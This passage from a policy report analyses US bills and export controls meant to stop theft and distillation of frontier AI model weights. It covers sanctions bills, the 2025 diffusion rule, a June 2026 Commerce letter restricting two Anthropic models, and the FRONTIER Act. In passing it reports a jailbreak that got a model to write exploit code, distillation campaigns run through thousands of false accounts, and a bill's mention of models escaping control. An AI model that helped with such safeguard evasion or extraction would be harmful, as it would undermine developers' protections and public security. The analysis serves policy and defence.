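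The operative text of H.R. 8283 doesn't treat extraction as theft of a trade secret, although the bill's title includes the word "theft". IAPS wants Congress to add a clause declaring that extraction is trade secret theft, which would help the State Department use the sanctions law it applied to Linwei Ding's company in October.

The clause would be hard to apply to ordinary answers, which aren't secret because a developer sells them to anyone who signs up. American trade secret law also lets people reverse engineer a product they obtained honestly. A developer has a better claim over reasoning that it hides from customers, which Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct. Using false accounts also weakens a reverse engineering defense, because it is a dishonest way to obtain access.

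Critics also point out that American developers built their models largely from other people's work, often without permission, and face lawsuits over it. Johnson raises this objection in both reports, and Fortune covered Anthropic's February accusations as a dispute about the line between theft and standard industry practice. Developers that consider it fair to train on published writing have some difficulty explaining why rivals should not be allowed to train on their models' output.

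Supporters of the bills can reply that the two cases differ in how the copier got access, since reading a public web page doesn't require thousands of false identities. This distinction is fair for the campaigns Anthropic describes, but it doesn't justify the part of the bills that covers a mere breach of terms. Supporters can also argue that a model that can find software flaws is just as dangerous when it is copied from a company with a poor record on copyright. That argument justifies controlling dangerous abilities, but the bills protect every closed American model, including harmless ones.

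"Fraud" describes the known campaigns more accurately than "theft", and a law could punish them as fraud without settling who owns a model's answers.

### The risk to legitimate research

The provision on terms of use has drawn the sharpest criticism. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado objects that these terms are private contracts that vary between companies, change often and prohibit many harmless activities. Under both sanctions bills, a developer could expand what the government may punish by changing its terms of use.

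Suppose a researcher in Switzerland pays for an account in her own name and trains a small model on 10,000 answers to study how models learn. If the terms of service forbid this, she has carried out a model extraction attack and become an entity of concern. The Commerce Department would probably not pursue her, and under H.R. 8283 the President could decline to impose sanctions. Under the BLADE Act, she would be sanctioned once the department identified her, unless the President granted a waiver. A university lawyer might reasonably advise against the project.

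Maldonado would require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract abilities. This standard would still cover every campaign Anthropic has described, but not the Swiss researcher. It would also leave out a foreign company that copied openly from accounts in its own name, though the developer could see who was doing it and close the accounts.

Maldonado also wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing. Testing is mostly safe without this protection, because someone who queries a model only to measure its errors isn't training another one. A broad exemption would be easy to abuse. Anthropic lists educational accounts and security research programmes among the routes copiers exploit most often, so an exemption should depend on what the researcher does, not on the type of account.

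A wrongly accused company would have few protections. Neither sanctions bill requires the government to publish its evidence or includes an appeals process. Officials would probably depend heavily on reports from developers, who compete with the companies they accuse. Proxy networks make mistakes more likely because they mix customers' traffic. Maldonado proposes a public summary of the evidence for each listing, which could leave out classified sources. Such a summary would also have shown what evidence Kratsios had for his accusation against Moonshot.

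### Whether sanctions would deter

Harrigan's upper estimate is that copying a model costs 10 per cent as much as developing the original. At that rate, a company that copied a model as expensive as GPT-4 would save about $70 million. If the company expected a 50 per cent chance of being punished, the penalty would have to cost it more than $140 million to outweigh the saving. A freeze on Alibaba's American property could cost the company far more than that because it has foreign investors and customers. A small seller of false accounts has much less to lose and can reopen under another name.

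FDD Action argues that the House bill would close a loophole in chip controls, since a Chinese company short of computing power can distil an American model instead of doing all the training itself. Anthropic says large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so cutting off a company's chip supply would limit both its own training and its distillation. This is the best argument for using the Entity List, but it depends on the list keeping chips from the companies on it.

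Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI, is already on the Entity List, yet the September advisory names it among the six distillers. According to the November House report, NIST found one of its models to be better at hacking than any other model with downloadable weights. The listing may still have slowed Zhipu, since nobody knows what it would have built with free access to American chips. But the threat of being listed again would do little to deter a company that already works under these restrictions.

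Companies can also get computing power elsewhere. Kratsios said that Moonshot had trained on advanced Nvidia servers, either newly acquired or in Thailand. IAPS therefore wants officials who license chips to consider distillation and the risk that copiers will rent chips in third countries. It also proposes barring federal agencies from using models made by entities of concern. Those companies would lose some business, and no one would have to find their assets.

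Timing is another weakness. The alleged Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, while the first mandatory penalties under the BLADE Act could come seven months after enactment. By then an attacker may have finished its model and published the weights, and sanctions can't undo that release. Later cases could move faster because the Commerce Department would check for attacks routinely, but it would still need time to confirm who was responsible.

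Developers can act against distillation sooner than the government can impose sanctions. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic has since built tools to recognise coordinated accounts, tightened identity checks, and started working on ways to make its answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. These defences don't depend on a foreign company fearing American law, and they would also protect against copiers the government never identifies. Sanctions are more useful against a large company that keeps trying to copy models after developers have blocked it, provided it still wants American chips, investors or customers.

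## Export controls on model weights: the 2025 rule and the 2026 letter to Anthropic

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends a technology abroad or shares it with foreigners. The Commerce Department has twice used export controls on frontier models. In January 2025 it issued a rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, but abandoned it before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep two new models away from foreign nationals, and lifted the order 18 days later. Neither measure could directly stop theft, because a licence requirement restricts what the owner of the weights does with them.

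### How export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export control system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, each with a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The bureau can refuse a licence or grant one with conditions. It also writes licence exceptions, which let exporters skip the application if they meet certain terms.

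The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) define a "deemed export" as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing leaves the country. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, it has exported the code to India. The rule stops applying to her once she becomes an American permanent resident or citizen, according to the bureau's *Deemed exports*. A French company that shares controlled American technology with a Chinese employee may also need a licence, as if it were sending the technology to China.

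The bureau normally adds controls by publishing a rule. It can also tell a single company that it now needs a licence by sending a private "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without public comment. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

### The 2025 control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. The bureau wanted worldwide coverage because thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. It saw some risk even when a trusted company held the weights in an allied country.

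The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bureau treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. An Nvidia H100 chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 8,000 years to reach that threshold, so a developer would need about 32,000 of them to reach it in three months.

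Better methods would soon have made this threshold out of date. Historically, the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability has halved every eight months. At that rate, two years after the rule, a developer could have matched a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the computing power, and the rule would not have covered the new model.

An exception eased the worldwide requirement by letting companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories export their closed weights without a licence, except to places under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Otherwise, a company could have avoided the control by training its model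 in another country.

The bureau wanted to control where the weights were while letting most of the world use American models, so it placed no new limits on using a model through an app or API. It also left open-weight models out of the controls, since their developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

### Security conditions for data centres abroad

The bureau came closest to preventing theft in the conditions it set for "validated end users", data-centre companies it approved in advance to receive large numbers of chips. These companies could store controlled weights in the United States or an allied country. Only those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or an allied country could store weights in most other countries, and only in facilities that met security requirements. None could store them in China, Russia or any other country under an arms embargo.

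The requirements, in the version published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, were fairly specific:

- **Computers.** Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the federal programme for approving cloud services, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. Weights had to sit on dedicated devices that no other organisation used.
- **Buildings.** Server areas could have no windows. The site needed a round-the-clock guard patrol, or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.
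- **Staff.** Companies had to exclude from unescorted access anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country. They also had to run a programme against insider threats.

The bureau required the highest level of protection for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of both model weights and secret training methods. The conditions therefore covered tampering and disruption as well as theft. Section 6601 is less clear on several of these points.

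Companies also had to limit how fast information could leave through every interface to the weights. If a thief could extract the whole model through an interface within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months requires about 500 kilobits a second. At four bytes per token, that is about 16,000 tokens a second, or 160 customers each receiving 100 tokens a second, which almost any commercial service would exceed.

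The bureau allowed such services but required them to use an API that returns answers rather than files. A strict limit on outgoing data would have forbidden the services entirely. The compromise was workable, but it depended on the API having no flaw that would let an intruder reach the weights.

Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet most of these security requirements, and until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rest of the rule. On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the whole rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The second objection was mainly about limits on chip sales, but rescinding the rule also removed its protection for model weights.

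Commerce told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it. More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as subject to a non-enforcement policy. Commerce does not appear to have issued a new general control on weights.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

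Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without an "individually-validated license", according to Bloomberg's report on the text, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed. He cited one power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and another to control items at risk of reaching a foreign military's intelligence services. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter.

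The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at once, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

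Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed nothing special, reporting that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, blocking Fable 5 withheld little from foreign hackers. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, and the Amazon report is not public, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. But Commerce published no evidence to the contrary. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told a House hearing in July only that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

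### How the controls ended

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to again provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had decided appropriate safeguards were in place. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

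Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry. Only the last of these commitments might extend to protecting weights.

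| | Diffusion rule, 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Closed weights above 10²⁶ training operations, and advanced chips | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Use through an API | No new limits | Commerce treated it as an export |
| Security conditions for weights | Detailed, for data centres abroad | None reported |
| How Commerce issued it | Published rule, with a request for comments | Private letter to one company |
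| What happened | Abandoned before companies had to comply | In force from 12 to 30 June |

The letter still influences other developers. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, they can voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the hearing that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, so the arrangement depends partly on the threat of another letter and is not entirely voluntary. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

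### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Commerce's legal case was weakest on customers' remote use of the model, the issue that affected the most people. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user gets no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website after the letter.

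Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible response from Commerce, that access to a model might amount to releasing it because a rival can distil the model from its answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the risk of reconstruction doesn't make releasing object code a deemed export, the risk of distillation is a doubtful reason to treat providing answers as one.

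A more promising argument is that some answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. That might justify controls on particular dangerous answers, but it does less to justify a ban on every foreign user, including those with harmless requests, unless Commerce could show that the safeguards didn't work.

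The military-intelligence provision was also an odd fit, because it concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter to Anthropic applied worldwide. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) what evidence supported the finding and whether freely downloadable models had the same abilities. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the required process for consulting other agencies and the public. Kessler later said that is-informed letters didn't need a review by other agencies.

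An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The Commerce Department lifted it a week later, so the court may never decide whether remote use is an export.

These doubts matter much less for a control on weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving someone access to them is probably a release. A control meant to keep weights out of foreign hands could therefore avoid the main legal problem by leaving ordinary use of the models unrestricted, as the 2025 rule did.

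### Why stolen weights need chips

American export controls on chips would limit what a Chinese company could do with a stolen frontier model, because it would need computers to run the model. China can make or buy fewer advanced chips than the United States, partly because of these controls. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders think this shortage leaves the country about two years behind.

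Export controls on chips limit a thief less than they limit a developer, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A one-terabyte model that took 32,000 H100s three months to train fits in the memory of about 16, so a thief could run a copy on those. With 1,600 chips, the thief could run about 100 copies, and with 160,000, about 10,000.

Export controls on chips are therefore a good second line of defence only against uses of a stolen model that require many chips. A country that wanted to automate much of its AI research, or offer the model to millions of people, would need vast numbers of them. The controls offer little protection against smaller uses, since an intelligence service may need only a few copies of the model to search for flaws in one power company's software.

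Controls on weights fill part of this gap. The bureau wrote the 2025 rule to restrict both the chips needed to train a frontier model and the model's weights, because restricting only one would leave a way around the controls. For example, the rule let a customer in most countries buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, which is too few to train a frontier model but enough to run roughly 100 copies of a stolen one.

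R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials enforce them by tracking goods with serial numbers. Model weights have no serial numbers, and nobody can inspect every file that crosses a border. This is a strong argument against relying on weight controls alone, but it also supports combining them with controls on chips, which officials can count.

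A company barred from buying chips could rent them in another country's data centre and run stolen weights there. The Remote Access Security Act would close part of this gap by letting Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items, although a cloud company may not know which model a customer is running. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by the end of June.

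### A thief applies for no licence

The 2025 rule would have required a developer to get permission before sending a model's weights to China, but a thief would have ignored that requirement. If a Chinese intelligence officer had broken into a developer's servers in Virginia and copied a model to Shanghai, the rule would have made the transfer illegal, but the break-in was already illegal under existing law.

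The 2026 order removed users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but left the weights on Anthropic's servers. A spy who already had a copy of the weights could have kept using it throughout those 18 days. American security teams that relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws in their systems could not use it for at least the first two weeks.

A ban on foreign users also does little to prevent distillation. The copiers Anthropic described in February used thousands of false accounts, so asking users their nationality would not have stopped them. The shutdown stopped them only because it cut off all users. Entity List sanctions, which the distillation bills would use, at least target the companies responsible.

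An export control has some value against insiders. Prosecutors lost the espionage charges against Linwei Ding because they could not prove that he meant to benefit China's government. Under a worldwide control on model weights, they could charge an employee with unlawful export for knowingly uploading weights to a foreign server, without proving whom the employee wanted to help.

### What licence conditions could achieve

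The better argument for export controls is that they can make model weights harder to steal. A company that wants to build data centres abroad has a strong reason to accept inspections, staff vetting and limits on outgoing data if it can't get approval without them. The 2025 rule would have let the government revoke that approval if the company stopped complying. The NSA's guidance under Section 6601 is voluntary, so a company wouldn't lose any approval by ignoring it.

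A licence condition could also cover a developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon and has no duties under Section 1513. If such a developer wanted to keep an unreleased model in a foreign data centre, Commerce could require the developer to protect the model as a condition of the licence.

Export controls leave a gap when a developer keeps all its weights in the United States. Commerce then has no foreign shipment to license, even though the developer's domestic servers may be the best target. The 2025 rule might have helped a little by discouraging extra copies abroad, but the bureau accepted that American developers may need to store some weights abroad to serve customers there well.

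Commerce could in theory use the deemed-export rule to regulate the security of weights on domestic servers. Frontier developers employ many foreign citizens, and those who handle the weights would need licences if the weights were a controlled technology. Commerce could then require developers to limit who can copy a model and to record every access. This would be a roundabout way to improve security, and it would tie the precautions to foreign researchers even though they are just as necessary for American researchers.

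A direct security duty on developers would be simpler and could cover every copy of a model, regardless of where the developer stored it or who worked for the developer. But Commerce already has the power to impose export controls, so it could act while Congress was still debating a new law.

### Cost, foreign staff and open weights

The burden on companies depends on what Commerce controls. Rules on storing weights affect a few developers and data-centre companies, which can plan for outside assessments and more secure buildings, while rules on who may use a model affect every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to check the nationality of people who use AI. In a company with offices in several countries, such controls could mean that colleagues on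 the same project have different tools.

Sudden controls also harm people trying to improve security. More than 80 security executives and specialists asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A licensing system with published terms would do less damage, but the bureau would need enough technical staff to decide applications quickly, because a model that waits six months for a licence may lose much of its lead.

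Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights could keep some of the foreign researchers needed to fix a dangerous model from working on it. Over time, he argues, it could also make it very difficult for American developers to recruit the foreign talent their lead depends on. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees before he restored public access, which suggests that Commerce recognised at least the first of these problems.

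Supporters of an export control can reply that foreign employees may face pressure from governments at home. That justifies carefully vetting people with access to weights, but not a test based only on citizenship, which would exclude a trusted Canadian engineer and admit an American who was selling secrets. Limiting access and requiring a second person's approval protect against theft by foreign and American employees alike, and most researchers don't need to copy the weights anyway.

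The last objection concerns models that anyone can download. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the 2025 rule restricted access to the means of producing models but left openly published models online. The rule's security conditions did not prevent a company from intentionally publishing its weights, and constitutional protection for code as speech would make a ban on publication hard to defend. Cheung and Wang add that the United States has no legal tool for regulating published weights, and that Beijing's support for open-weight models takes advantage of this.

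The exemption did not make theft any easier, and a control on closed weights is still worthwhile if closed models can do dangerous things that open ones can't. The control becomes less useful as open models catch up, so Commerce would need to review which models it covers and remove those that would no longer give a thief anything beyond what open models provide. Such a review should consider evidence like Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce Fable 5's exploit.

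China may itself reduce the supply of open models. Cheung and Wang report that Beijing is moving towards a system in which companies could freely release basic models but would have to submit frontier models for security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China. If Beijing does this, foreign companies will have fewer strong Chinese models to download, and the weights of closed American models will be more valuable to steal.

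## The FRONTIER Act and other bills that put duties on AI developers

No federal law specifically requires a developer to protect its model weights if it keeps them in the United States and sells nothing to the Pentagon. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require large developers to publish a plan for securing their weights and follow it, and would require any developer of a frontier model to report stolen weights within 72 hours. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced the bill on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Congress has not passed it. California has had a weaker form of both duties since January 2026, while the White House relies on voluntary commitments.

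### Who the bill covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to any company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ computing operations, the same as in the abandoned export rule of 2025. A company's duties grow with its size, which the bill measures over the past 36 months, counting affiliates.

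| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each new model it deploys |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | The same, plus a security and safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | All of these, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

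A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on a model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. The bill would require it to report a theft of its weights but not to protect them, even though a foreign state would want an unreleased model that is ahead of everything on the market. Congress could fix this by letting a company qualify for a higher tier on spending alone.

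A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. As with the export rule, better methods would gradually let developers match today's threshold models with less computing and fall outside the bill. The sponsors presumably wanted to spare small companies as computing gets cheaper. But the bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider better methods when setting the threshold, and better methods are usually a reason to lower it.

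### The duty to secure weights

A large developer would have to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. Among other subjects, the framework would have to cover cybersecurity to protect "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The developer would have to publish it within a year of enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later.

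The framework must apply to every frontier model the developer has, including those it uses only internally. This is the bill's main advantage over the Pentagon's contract rules, which may not cover a model the Pentagon hasn't bought. The word "modification" also covers one kind of sabotage, tampering with the weights. The security clause doesn't mention algorithmic insights, source code, training data or keeping a data centre running.

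The clause's protection would depend on regulations that don't yet exist. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would have to review them every year. These could require something like RAND's third security level, or only that each developer describe what it already does. Without a demanding minimum, developers would have a reason to promise less, because they must comply with their own frameworks. A developer would break the law if it pledged to stop state hackers and fell short, but probably not if it had pledged only to "limit access as appropriate."

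The drafting also has a gap. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that frameworks must conform to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, but that requirement does not appear in section 4, which creates the duty to have a framework and sets the fines for breaking it. Without an added sentence to settle the matter, a developer's lawyers could argue that a framework that covers every subject in section 4 is lawful even if it falls below the minimum.

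### Who would check

Every year a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had substantially complied with its framework. Neither company could own a stake in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the findings. The auditor would see unredacted records and systems, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the report. The audit would reveal whether a developer had failed to enforce a promised rule, such as two-person approval for copying weights, but the auditor would not have to assess whether the rule was adequate.

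An independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary would report at least every six months on whether a very large developer's framework and practices were adequate. If the organisation recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about them.

The bill judges adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone develop a biological or other listed weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Because the definition includes risks from how a developer stores a model, a verifier could consider the danger that a thief would use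 stolen weights to build such a weapon, but not the loss of the American lead to China, which most worries the sponsors of the other bills. A verifier might therefore reasonably accept fairly weak security for a model that is valuable but not dangerous.

Verification creates its own security risks, since the verifier's staff would need broad access and its reports would describe a developer's weaknesses in one document. The bill lets developers impose security rules on verifiers and exempts the reports from public records requests. Verifiers must be qualified and independent of the industry, but the bill doesn't require them to pass background checks or use secure computers, as Pentagon contractors doing classified work must. The Under Secretary could add both requirements when writing the licensing rules.

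Verifiers would also risk little more than their licence if they made a bad assessment, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, firms might be reluctant to take the work, since one missed flaw could bankrupt them.

### When a theft becomes a reportable incident

The bill defines a "critical safety incident" to include any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out), even if nobody is harmed. A developer of any size would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

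The definition would cover an intruder who reached the stored weights but failed to copy them, because access is enough, but not one whom the developer stopped just before that. It would also miss several past attacks. The intruder who learned OpenAI's design secrets from its messaging system in 2023 did not need access to any weights, and neither did Linwei Ding. The contractors who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview used the model without obtaining its weights, and distillers do the same on a larger scale.

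Data poisoning is harder to classify as an unauthorised modification, and a court could decide either way. A saboteur who plants material in a training set changes the resulting weights, but does so through the developer's own training program.

The reports would go to the Under Secretary, who would have to restrict them to officials who need to know. The bill doesn't require anyone to share the reports with the NSA or the FBI, the agencies best able to identify a foreign intelligence service and warn its other targets. Yet any state attorney general could opt in to receive them, so details of an unfixed weakness might reach dozens of state offices before they reached the NSA. The Under Secretary could write rules for secure transmission, but sending states a summary would be safer for most of their purposes.

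The 72-hour reporting limit helps only after someone notices a theft. Google overlooked Ding's uploads for 19 months. If a developer took that long to notice that its weights had been stolen, a report three days later would be nearly useless for stopping the thief, though it could still help other developers look for the same intruder.

### Penalties and emergency orders

A developer that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million for each violation, with each day counting as a new violation, so reporting a theft 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. The US Attorney General and the attorney general of any state that had opted in could sue. A developer that followed its framework and reported on time would owe nothing if a foreign government still stole its weights, which gives it less reason to conceal the theft.

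The fines would matter more to smaller companies. A developer at the threshold for "large" would spend about $900,000 a day on AI, so the fine for a single continuing violation could double that spending. A developer at the threshold for "very large" would spend about $9 million a day, and the same fine would add 11 per cent. Several violations at once would cost more, and a court could also order the developer to comply.

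The fine for violating the registration requirements is smaller, at $10,000 a day, but one of those requirements is relevant to foreign influence. Privately held developers would have to name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more. Publicly traded developers would have to name only owners of 50 per cent or more, so a foreign investor with a 20 per cent stake would not appear in the filing.

The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend or restrict work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could depend on whether particular security measures were in place. For example, the Secretary could forbid further training until the developer had closed a route that thieves were using. The bill lists development, deployment and internal use as activities the order could cover, but not storage, so the Secretary might be unable to act against a developer that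 had shelved a dangerous model on a badly protected server. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to ten years in prison.

Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under this section. The section clearly shows the influence of June's unexplained export-control letter to Anthropic. The Secretary would have to give reasons and usually let the developer respond first. But a provisional order could last 45 days, and until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. Another 18-day shutdown could therefore end without a judge considering whether it was justified. The Secretary might also avoid these limits by basing a restriction on some other danger, such as military use by a rival.

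### California, New York and the effect on state law

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the model for much of this. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased model weights against outsiders and insiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The reporting duty in California's SB 53 is much weaker than it looks, because the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it only to speed up its own research, the developer would not have to report the theft. Developers have 15 days to report a theft that does qualify. The FRONTIER Act drops the condition about injury, which is its most useful change to the California text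 for protecting models from theft.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to closely resemble SB 53, but it will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. That helps explain why neither law specifies how secure developers' model weights must be.

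The federal bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting, which expressly includes reports of stolen model weights. The bill's sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

A state law that only required developers to keep weights on isolated servers might survive, because it wouldn't regulate disclosure, auditing or reporting. California could perhaps pass one and require stronger protection than federal law does. The sponsors probably didn't intend that, and developers would argue in court that such a law conflicts with the federal scheme.

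A more immediate problem is that the ban on state laws could take effect before the federal duties do. The bill sets no later start date for the ban, so it would presumably apply on enactment. Federal frameworks would not be due for a year, and the Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. In the meantime, developers might have no state or federal duty to publish how they protect weights. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

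Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the ban has no end date. It would also prefer that companies not decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model justify the risk. The first objection is stronger on security grounds, because without an end date a weak federal minimum would bind the states in those three areas until Congress acted again, however much the threat had grown.

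### What the June draft contained

The bill grew out of the much larger *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June. The 269-page draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). It combined several existing bills and covered subjects ranging from workforce training to fraud (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). For many developers, the rules on frontier models were the most important part (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

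The FRONTIER Act kept those rules with some changes. The sponsors retained the published frameworks, the licensed verifiers and the definition of an incident involving weights. They added spending to the size tests, which in June had used only annual revenue, and added cyber weapons to the list of catastrophic dangers. They also removed a category of reportable incident, any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", that might have covered every successful jailbreak.

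Several provisions that would have helped against theft and sabotage did not survive:

- Section 321 called for a federal report on the security of model weights, data centres and open-source software. The new bill's only comparable study is of the market for verifiers.
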